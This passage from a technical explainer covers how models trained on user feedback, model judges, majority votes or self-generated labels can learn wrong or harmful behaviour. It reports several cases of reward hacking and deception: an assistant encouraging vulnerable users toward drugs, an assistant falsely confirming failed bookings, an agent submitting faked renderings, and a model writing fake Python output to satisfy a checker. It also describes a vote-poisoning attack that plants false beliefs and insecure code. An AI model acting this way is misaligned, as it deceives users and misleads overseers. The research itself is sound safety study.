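$$L_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = 1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\left[\log \rho_\theta(y) - z_0\right]\big)$$

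The baseline $z_0$ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point overall. Training makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model had been through safety training. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage users who expressed a strong desire to do something harmful, such as take drugs, because those users approved of encouragement.

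In the first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

Training on user approval can reward a model for treating vulnerable users differently. Suppose 98% of users approve only of sound advice and the other 2%, who are vulnerable, approve only of encouragement. A model that treats everyone alike can get at most 98% approval, but one that can tell the groups apart can get 100%. In an A/B test, the extra two points would look like an improvement, and a reviewer who read 20 random conversations would have a two-thirds chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

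Standard tests were little better at detecting the harm. The models trained on user feedback often scored about the same as before on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training data, didn't reduce the harm much, but it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer could wrongly conclude that it had worked. The model's written reasoning was also misleading, since it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

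Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings but led to a subtler problem in the booking setting. There, the booking tool failed, and users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted this. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded when trained without the filter, and to talk users out of the trip when trained with it, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

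Experiments with simulated users don't show how often this happens in real products. The researchers designed the feedback to reward harmful behaviour, and the users' backgrounds contained clues about who was vulnerable. Still, the result of the 2% experiment requires only a small group of people who sometimes approve of bad advice, and any product with hundreds of millions of users surely has such a group. Models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. A stronger model would probably be better at recognising such people, though it might also start with more robust safety training.

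### Votes for false information

Some users may give bad feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied what a person could do with an ordinary account, which lets them write requests and vote on the model's answers but not write the answers. The simulated attacker prompted the model so that it sometimes produced a false statement, then voted for the false versions.

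The researchers trained small open models, mainly Zephyr 7B, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the model chose the false one 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's general knowledge scores hardly changed, so a routine test wouldn't have revealed the attack.

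Honest votes did little to weaken the effect of the malicious ones. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the malicious votes all push the model in the same direction, while honest votes on unrelated subjects don't counteract them.

The attack was much weaker on open-ended questions. At ordinary volumes, the model's answers about the invented animal and the news reverted to its prior knowledge. Even with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers were false. The training method also mattered. Hillel and colleagues call the results with DPO comparable to those with KTO, but their DPO figures are only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones.

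Insecure code was the exception. With 200 malicious examples, 60% of the model's freely generated answers to coding tasks contained a setting that turns off a security check on internet connections. This was probably easier because the model could already write the code both ways, and the votes only had to make the insecure way more likely. The tenant's question may be similar, since a model will have been trained on many texts claiming that a signed lease is binding, and a group of landlords would only have to make that answer more likely.

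Commercial developers may have defences that these experiments lacked. They can look for coordinated votes or limit how much each account contributes, but the limit would have to be strict. Under OpenAI's cap of 200 requests per user for InstructGPT, one person could have supplied all 100 malicious examples about financial news.

### Do real users expose the hacks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that the cheating is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object if it doesn't work, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

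Users can expose a reward hack if they notice it and the developer considers evidence other than the reward. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI withdrew it a few days after releasing it to the public. The complaints that exposed the flattery came largely through social media, while the ratings and usage figures in the A/B test had favoured the model.

Developers also find reward hacks without help from users. Cursor discovered Composer's excessive questions by monitoring how often the model made edits. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* also reports unexpected reward hacking in simulated tasks with no customers, where the model had to rebuild features that another agent had removed from a codebase.

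Cursor's argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want. Jackson and colleagues write that if it truly does, raising the reward leads to a better model by definition. That is correct, but reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture what users want.

The booking experiment is a harder test, because the users couldn't see that the tool had failed. They approved of the false confirmation, and training made such confirmations more common. A real traveller might discover at the airport three weeks later that the confirmation was false. A developer releasing a new version every five hours would have released about 100 more by then, the first of them already trained on the traveller's approval. A complaint from the traveller would help only if the developer could connect it to the old conversation.

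Errors in code can go unnoticed for longer. If an edit turns off the security check, the program still runs normally, so the programmer has no reason to delete the edit or complain. The edit would count as a success on both of Cursor's measures of user satisfaction. The company expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This should help with failures visible in the result, but users will also have more work to inspect and more places to miss a mistake.

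In the booking case, the developer could solve much of the problem without relying on the user. The system's log records the failed call, so a program can compare it with the assistant's claim and penalise a false confirmation. A security scanner can likewise search code for the disabled check. But no log contains the right answer to the tenant's question. If she believes the confident answer and pays, the developer never gets the kind of bug report Cursor describes, because she doesn't know anything is wrong.

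## When models supply the labels

If the tenant can't recognise a wrong answer and the developer can't pay a lawyer to read every chat, the developer can use another model to label the answers. People still have to specify something. They may write detailed criteria for the model to apply, or only collect many answers to a question and treat the most common one as correct. At the extreme, they describe the task in one sentence and keep whichever labels are most consistent with one another. The less people specify, the more the labels depend on what the model has already learned.

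### A judge with written criteria

A model judge usually works like this:

1. People write down what makes an answer good. Anthropic's constitutional AI, from 2022, used short general principles, while a marking scheme lists specific points that an answer should contain.
2. The judge receives the request, the criteria and one or two answers. It decides whether each criterion is met, or picks the better answer.
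3. The developer turns the verdicts into a score, or trains a reward model on the choices.
4. Training then proceeds as it would with human judgements.

With yes-or-no criteria, the score can be a weighted average, where $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight people gave that criterion:

$$R(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k(x, y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here is an invented marking scheme for the tenant's question, applied by one judge that uses the rules of May 2026 and another that treats the clause as still enforceable.

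| Criterion | Weight | Informed judge: confident / hedged | Uninformed judge: confident / hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the current law correctly | 3 | no / yes | yes / no |
| Says who the rule doesn't cover | 1 | no / yes | no / yes |
| Tells the tenant what to do next | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Score | | 0.2 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

The scheme sensibly gives the law the most weight, but it relies on the judge to supply the law. If the judge gets the law wrong, the heavy weight makes the damage worse. The correct rule could be written into the scheme, but then someone has to look it up for every kind of question.

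A model judge can do about as well as a crowdworker, even with a very short criterion. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. They asked ten times for each pair and kept the majority verdict. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters trained on these labels agreed with the majority view of four people 65.2% of the time, compared with 65.5% after training on crowdworkers' labels. Both figures are modest, since guessing would get 50%.

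AI judges can also share experts' overall preferences on harder work. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper that compared reviews of unpublished research papers. An AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI-written reviews to those of well-paid human experts in the large majority of cases. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the judge and the editors agreed about individual papers more often than they would by chance. If each independently preferred the AI's review 80% of the time, they would still agree on 68% of papers.

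The clearest measured failure comes from the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt 240 real freelance projects and people decide whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety, which co-developed the index, tested whether an automated judge could replace the people by calibrating it on older models and then applying it to newer ones. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, the judge overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly 3 and Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5. People had accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's.

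In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked renderings. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect its geometry to detect the fakes, a kind of work agents are still bad at.

The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it might still be useful for choosing between them. Training on its verdicts is riskier. Suppose an agent attempts the same project ten times, fails openly nine times and fakes the renderings once. If the judge accepts the fake, that attempt scores 1 while the others score 0, and the training update makes faking more likely. People could check a sample of the judge's verdicts and correct for how much it overrates on average, but that fake would still be rewarded.

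### Judges that prefer their own work

The research on user feedback found that model judges often favour revisions that change the style over ones that fix the problem a user complained about. Judges can also favour their own writing. Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce this self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

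A model can also misinterpret its own results. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them on the points it would expect a human employee to get right. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met this standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. If a model grading this report made the same mistake, it would give the report credit for an interesting result.

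How much self-preference matters depends on what the judge compares. If the judge adds the same bonus to everything a model writes, the bonus cancels when that model wrote both answers, but not when a person wrote one of them. Suppose a human answer deserves a score 0.5 higher than the model's, but the judge adds 1 to the model's score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge then picks the human answer only 38% of the time instead of 62%. With such a judge, iterative label refinement, which replaces demonstrations when the judge prefers the model's new answer, would discard good human work.

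A model judge's preference for AI writing isn't always a bias, since the journal editors in the Harvard study had it too. To tell whether it is one, someone other than the judge has to decide which work is better.

### Letting the model vote

A developer without a marking scheme can have a model answer the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Zuo and colleagues used this in 2025 for test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the very questions it has to answer, without their solutions. *TTVS* (2026) sets out the procedure. The model writes $N$ solutions, and a program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each. The label is the most frequent answer:

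$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a), \qquad R_i = \mathbb{1}(a_i = \hat{y})$$

Each solution scores 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning then makes the matching solutions more likely.

Voting works well in mathematics because there are many possible wrong answers. A model might get the right number in only 30% of its solutions, but if the other 70% are scattered over twenty different numbers, the right number still gets the most votes.

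Labels from GPT-4o's majority votes worked better for school mathematics than for questions about common misconceptions, although they were used to train Llama models rather than GPT-4o itself. When GPT-4o labelled solutions to school mathematics problems as right or wrong, a small Llama model trained on its labels reached 75.1% accuracy, compared with 78.1% when trained on the benchmark's reference labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a larger Llama reached 81.9% with GPT-4o's labels and 92.0% with the reference labels. Other weaknesses in GPT-4o's judgement may have contributed to the larger gap, but one would expect voting to work less well on TruthfulQA because a common misconception can easily receive most of the votes.

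A wrong majority-vote label does less damage when the other wrong answers are scattered. Suppose two of ten solutions give the same wrong number, one gives the right number, and the other seven give seven different wrong numbers. The label is wrong, but seven of the ten rewards are still right, because the seven scattered answers correctly score 0. *TRUER* (2026) calls this the "lucky hit" effect. However, the only two solutions that get a positive reward are still wrong.

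The tenant's question has no such protection, because the only possible verdicts are "enforceable" and "unenforceable", so a wrong label makes every reward wrong. Suppose seven of ten answers wrongly say the clause is enforceable. If each answer's baseline is the average score of the other nine, each of the seven gets a weight of 1 − 6/9 ≈ +0.33, and each of the three correct answers gets 0 − 7/9 ≈ −0.78. The next ten answers will probably contain an even larger wrong majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. Its method therefore verifies the solutions separately and uses the results to weight the votes.

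The average score can improve while this happens. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time on 70 yes-or-no questions and 20% of the time on another 30, for an average accuracy of 62%. If training makes it always give its majority answer to each question, its accuracy rises to 70%, but it now gets those 30 questions wrong every time.

As with human annotators, more votes don't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these errors can't generally be identified or corrected without outside supervision. Training a second model to verify the winning answers doesn't avoid the problem if its training data also comes from the votes.

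### Labels that fit together

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the main method in Wen and colleagues' paper, labels many examples together. People supply the unlabelled examples, each with a claim such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and a simple rule about which labels contradict each other. ICM then searches for a set of True and False labels that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another.

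The score has two parts. For the first, hide one label, show the model all the other examples with their labels, and record the probability it gives to the hidden label. Repeat this for every label in the dataset $D$ and add up the logarithms:

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

This is the mutual predictability. It is high if the labels all seem to follow the same idea. But a set where every label is True is also very predictable, so the second part counts contradictions. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if labels $i$ and $j$ contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The full score is:

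$$U(D) = \alpha\, \mathcal{P}(D) - \sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}$$

The number $\alpha$, which starts at 50, sets how much predictability counts against contradictions.

Wen and colleagues explain the score with four statements:

- $x_1$: telling lies does less harm than being honest
- $x_2$: being honest does less harm than telling lies
- $x_3$: cheating on unit tests does less harm than writing code that works
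- $x_4$: writing code that works does less harm than cheating on unit tests

The first two statements can't both be true, and neither can the last two. The rule also requires one statement in each pair to be true, which leaves four of the 16 possible sets of labels. The table shows three of those four, along with the set where every label is True. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity all four labels in a set have the same probability.

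| Labels for $x_1$ to $x_4$ | Probability of each label given the others | $\mathcal{P}(D)$ | Contradictions | $U(D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.98 | −0.08 | 4 | −8 |

Among the consistent sets, the first wins easily because it favours honesty and correct code, which fits what the model has learned about harmlessness. The second set is equally consistent but reverses the concept, and the third favours both honesty and cheating on tests.

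With these numbers, the set where everything is True scores best of all, despite its contradictions (two pairs, each counted in both directions). Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score did leave many contradictions in practice, so the search also repairs them directly:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given all the current labels.
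3. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent combination for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Compare the new score with the old one. If the change $\Delta$ is positive, accept the new labels. Otherwise, accept them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.
5. Repeat, revisiting earlier labels as well as adding new ones.

The temperature $T$ falls as the search goes on. At step $n$ it is $10/(1 + 0.99 \ln n)$, but never below 0.01. The search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at the first step, but only 2% of the time at step 1,000. Accepting such changes early on helps the search escape from a bad set of labels that no single change would improve. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, final accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

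### How well the labels worked

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples with labels from ICM or from the benchmark.

| Task | Trained on the benchmark's labels | Trained on ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% |

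ICM did better than ordinary human labels, as the third row shows. On a fourth task, the model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, again within a point of the reference labels, while human annotators reached 60%.

ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the model would have made many of the mistakes in ICM's labels anyway, and training neither adds nor removes them.

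Much of ICM's success may come from getting the model to use knowledge it already has on fairly easy benchmarks. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues show that putting a few randomly labelled examples in a pretrained model's prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between its performance with no examples and with many correctly labelled ones. The examples seem to clarify the task, even if their labels are wrong. Feeding the model's predictions back in as new examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83–100% of the gap.

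The TruthfulQA result also has a flaw. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the benchmark's consistency rule grouped answers by their true labels. For a question about Europe's biggest city that isn't a capital, for example, the rule required London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg to get the same label. If the model recognised one as wrong, the rule marked the rest wrong too.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A developer without correct labels wouldn't know to stop at 75%. With about 30,000 training examples, correct labels added roughly 10 percentage points to accuracy, while the simple label-free methods mostly either failed to improve accuracy or collapsed. Nobody has tested ICM itself at that scale.

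### An assistant trained on 5,000 self-labelled pairs

In the most ambitious test, the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The full search would have been too slow for such long examples, so the researchers used a variant that divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, uses that model to relabel the remaining part, and repeats.

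The researchers used the labels to train a reward model, then used that model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. On average, the two assistants scored about the same. The first did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, perhaps because the human labels for those subjects were especially good.

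However, another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, did the scoring, so the assistants' equal scores don't establish that their answers were equally correct. The scores could be biased toward either assistant. The Opus model may make some of the same mistakes as Sonnet, which would help the self-labelled assistant, or it may have been trained on human labels similar to those used for the other assistant, which would help that one.

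Wen and colleagues also tested the two reward models directly on RewardBench, which has reference labels. The model trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs did better on average. On two difficult parts of the test, it got 66% right, while most of the other models scored close to chance. When trained on only 512 human-labelled pairs, it did about 6% worse than the self-labelled model, so self-labelling looks most attractive when human labels are scarce.

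### Why coherence might lead to truth

Neither part of ICM's score measures truth, so it isn't obvious why a high score should go with correct labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) attributes the link to a form of regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions so that a model doesn't just memorise its training examples.

In their account, the complexity of a set of answers is the number of bits needed to write it down, using a pretrained model's probabilities as the code. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the questions and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ the answers. The coherence is:

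$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p\big(a_i \mid s_i,\, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}\big)$$

The description then takes about $-\chi$ bits. Answers that follow a common principle need fewer bits, because each one makes the next easier to predict.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both their burgers and their fries. Everyone else is equally likely to choose mustard or another sauce for the burger and, independently, ketchup or another sauce for the fries. Mustard is then more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, both by 35% to 30%. But only 17.5% of people choose mustard and ketchup together, compared with 30% who choose mayonnaise for both. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair, at 1.74 bits compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

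ICM's objective is closely related to this definition, but it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Using only the earlier labels makes it possible to prove things about the definition.

The main results assume that someone has correctly labelled $N$ of the questions. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the accuracy of any set of answers on all the questions differs from its accuracy on the labelled ones by at most:

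$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 labelled questions, a description of 100 bits and $\delta = 0.05$, the difference is at most 32 percentage points. With a description of 1,000 bits, the limit is over 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues use this limit as the penalty and prove that the best code comes from the model closest to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available.

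"Best" here means only that the regulariser maximises a lower bound on accuracy in rare, very bad cases. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that another regulariser could do better in typical cases, and they haven't compared any. The proof also assumes that the order of the examples doesn't affect their total probability, which is only roughly true of real language models.

The biggest gap is that ICM has no labelled questions, and with $N = 0$ the formula gives no guarantee. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining can take the place of the labelled examples, because the model has already learned from many correct answers to similar questions. They give only a heuristic argument for this.

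The conjecture is plausible for school mathematics but much less so for the tenant's question. If a model was pretrained before May 2026, most of the leases and advice in its training data were written under the old rules. "The clause is binding if you signed it" is a simple principle that fits those texts, so labels that follow it could be highly coherent but wrong.

Their small experiments only partly support the theory. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using coherence to choose answers to 100 school maths questions, improved from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Its average peaked at 45.9% around halfway through, although picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates the peak. As with ICM's collapse, a developer would need correct labels to know when to stop.

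### Suns, professors and unanswerable questions

ICM can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun. They invented a preference for sun poems and counted the sun poem as the correct answer in every pair, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. A developer with an unusual house style or a new safety policy would have the same problem unless the task description explained the style or policy.

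The opposite problem is a feature that is too conspicuous. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests this and two other difficulties likely to occur in real data. Its methods include bootstrapped prompting, which reuses the model's predictions as examples, and probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. It doesn't test ICM, but bootstrapped prompting had produced labels of similar accuracy to ICM's with much less compute.

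In one test, the methods had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school maths problem. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that a professor had given one of the answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2, so the damage seems to depend on how much the feature stands out. A tenant's message that says "my letting agent says I have to pay" may have the same effect as the sentence about the professor.

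Clear instructions often didn't help. When the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness.

The second difficulty is unbalanced data. A log where most answers are good contains few examples of the bad answers a labelling method is supposed to catch. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 50%. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that relied on them exceeded 75%. A probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 87% with a large Llama model but only 67% with a small one.

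Imbalance wasn't always harmful. On the maths problems, some probes did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every solution was right. The second case is closer to what a developer would find in a good assistant's logs.

Some questions also have no correct answer, or none that the model can know. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling ones to the opinions. To measure this, they calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the maths:

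$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{maths scores})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{all scores})}$$

This measure is close to 100% if a method gives all the opinions the same middling score, and 50% if it scores opinions just like maths. Every label-free method stayed below 60%, including some that were good at the maths. A companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers correct.

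Combining several probes sometimes helped, as did combining label-free training with labels from an easier task, but neither helped reliably. The tests have limitations, since the models were fairly small by current standards and a deployment log is unlikely to mix school maths with political opinions. Still, production data often contains quoted authorities, rare failures and unanswerable questions.

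### Why nobody might notice

A labelling method that picks up the wrong feature, such as the letting agent's opinion, can still produce labels that are confident, free of contradictions and similar from one run to the next. A reward model trained on these labels will probably do well on held-out examples, because those are labelled the same way.

Testing on a benchmark doesn't solve this. A developer could find that the method nearly matches correct labels on ordinary maths problems, then apply it to chats full of quoted opinions, where it does much worse. A direct test would need correct labels for those chats, and the developer chose the method because it had no such labels. Canavan and colleagues warn about using such methods to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method doesn't work, the developer sees no violations, just as it would if there were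 none.

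## What is lost when nobody checks the training data

Models trained on unchecked labels often work well, because most labels are usually right and a pretrained model already contains a lot of knowledge. But the model may give more wrong answers, or become much more or much less confident than it should be. The developer may no longer know how often it is wrong. Training on wrong answers about one subject can also make a model behave badly on others. These problems can occur together, and how bad they are depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

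### Mistakes without a pattern

Suppose annotators mark lease clauses as enforceable or unenforceable. For one kind of clause, let $p$ be the share that a perfectly informed lawyer would mark unenforceable. Annotators give the opposite label with probability $r$, whatever the clause is about. The share of "unenforceable" labels in the data is then:

$$q = (1-r)p + r(1-p) = (1-2r)p + r$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives:

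$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2r)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $r$ is below one half, $q$ and $p$ are on the same side of one half. A model that learns the labels perfectly will therefore still favour the right verdict, even if 30% of the labels are wrong. At $r = 0.5$ the labels carry no information about the right verdict, and above that they favour the wrong one.

Random label errors do increase the number of labels needed. At $r = 0.3$, the gap between $p$ and one half appears only 0.4 times its true size. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller gap takes $1/0.4^2 = 6.25$ times as many. This figure applies when $p$ is near one half. The multiple is larger for lopsided questions (about 29 at $p = 0.95$), but these need very few labels to begin with.

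Random errors also distort confidence. If 95% of these clauses are unenforceable and 30% of labels are wrong, on average only $0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.3 = 68\%$ will be labeled unenforceable, and this figure can't exceed 70% for any clause. A developer who knows the error rate $r$ can recover the true rate $p$ from the labeled rate $q$, since $p = (q-r)/(1-2r)$. But $r$ can't be worked out from the labels alone. The same 68% would result from perfect labels if 68% of the clauses were unenforceable, or from labels that are wrong 20% of the time if 80% were. Agreement between annotators gives an estimate of $r$, but only if their mistakes are unrelated.

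Reinforcement learning can then turn this underconfidence into overconfidence, because it widens the gap in divided votes. At $\beta = 0.05$ and with equal starting probabilities, a 68% to 32% split becomes odds of about 3.5 million to 1. How often the assistant gives an answer is then almost no guide to how likely the answer is to be right.

### Mistakes with a pattern

Now suppose the annotators are reliable except on rent review clauses, where many of them remember the rules from before May 2026 and 60% of their labels are wrong. Only 40% of the labels for these clauses give the right verdict, so a model that fits the data will call them enforceable. Collecting more labels makes this worse:

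| Labels for this kind of clause | Chance that most of them are wrong |
|---|---|
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9999% |

The formula for random errors still applies, but separately to each kind of question. The flip rate has to be below one half for rent review clauses in particular, and a low average doesn't ensure this. If these clauses make up 2% of the data, and 60% of their labels and 5% of all other labels are wrong, the overall error rate is 6.1%. Even a developer who knew the overall rate would probably be satisfied with the labels.

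No statistical method can find this systematic label error from the labels alone, because the same data could come from accurate annotators in a country where most of these clauses are enforceable. Finding it requires outside information, such as the statute or whatever the model learned in pretraining.

### Errors in a reward

Reinforcement learning behaves similarly when the errors are random. Let $a$ be the chance that a checker accepts a right answer and $b$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the true score $R^*$ is 1 or 0, the average score the model receives is:

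$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid R^*] = b + (a-b)R^*$$

The baseline cancels the first $b$, so errors multiply the average update by $a-b$. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, calls this factor $J$. When the checker reverses a share $r$ of its verdicts at random, $J = 1-2r$, the same factor as before. Learning should be slower when $J$ is positive, stall when it is zero and go backwards when it is negative.

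Experiments partly support the formula. In one study in the review, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, and to 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where the formula predicts only slower learning. Slower learning also often means a worse final model, because training budgets are limited.

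Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that follow a pattern. They trained two small models on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always compute, and built specific faults into the checker. Wrongly rejecting correct answers did little lasting harm if the model could avoid whatever triggered the rejection. For example, when the checker rejected correct answers written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

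Wrongly accepting bad answers was more damaging. When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. This left little training signal for improvement, and the model's accuracy levelled off. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "python", the model began writing what looked like Python code, followed by an invented result. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

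The checker's error rate at the start didn't predict any of this, because the model hardly ever triggered the fault until training taught it to. Users who gave hearts to farewells created the same kind of fault in Meta's assistant, with "bye" in place of "python". So a developer who finds that a reward has a low error rate on old answers can't assume the rate will stay low.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

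The derivation for lease labels assumes a model with no opinion of its own. A large pretrained model may already know that a label is wrong, and developers hope that it will follow its own knowledge instead. In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed an experiment to test this, known as weak-to-strong generalisation:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels.
2. Let the teacher label new questions, with its usual mistakes, and train a large model (the student) on those labels.
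3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels for the same questions. This is the ceiling.

The result is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Lang, Huang and Li (2026) ran this in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with GPT-2 as the teacher and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. Each question was whether a proposed answer was right, so guessing would score about 50%.

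| Test | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46% |
| BoolQ (facts in a passage) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 4% |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 21% |

The student did better than its teacher on all three tests, which partly supports the hope. But if the teacher's mistakes on SciQ had been random, training on its labels would have been like training on roughly a twelfth as many correct ones, and a model that large would probably have ended close to the ceiling. The student finished more than 15 points below it. The most likely explanation is that the student learned patterns in the teacher's mistakes, as larger models did in the experiments on iterative label refinement.

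A more accurate teacher raised the student's scores, but the student still recovered only 45%, 18% and 21% of the gap. A training loss that rewarded the student's confidence in its own predictions raised the share of the gap recovered on SciQ from 46% to 61%, but on BoolQ it left the student worse than GPT-2. Lang and colleagues got better results by predicting which questions the student could answer and using the student's own labels only for those. With the more accurate teacher, this recovered 71%, 41% and 45% of the gap. However, they needed correct labels from other datasets to train that predictor.

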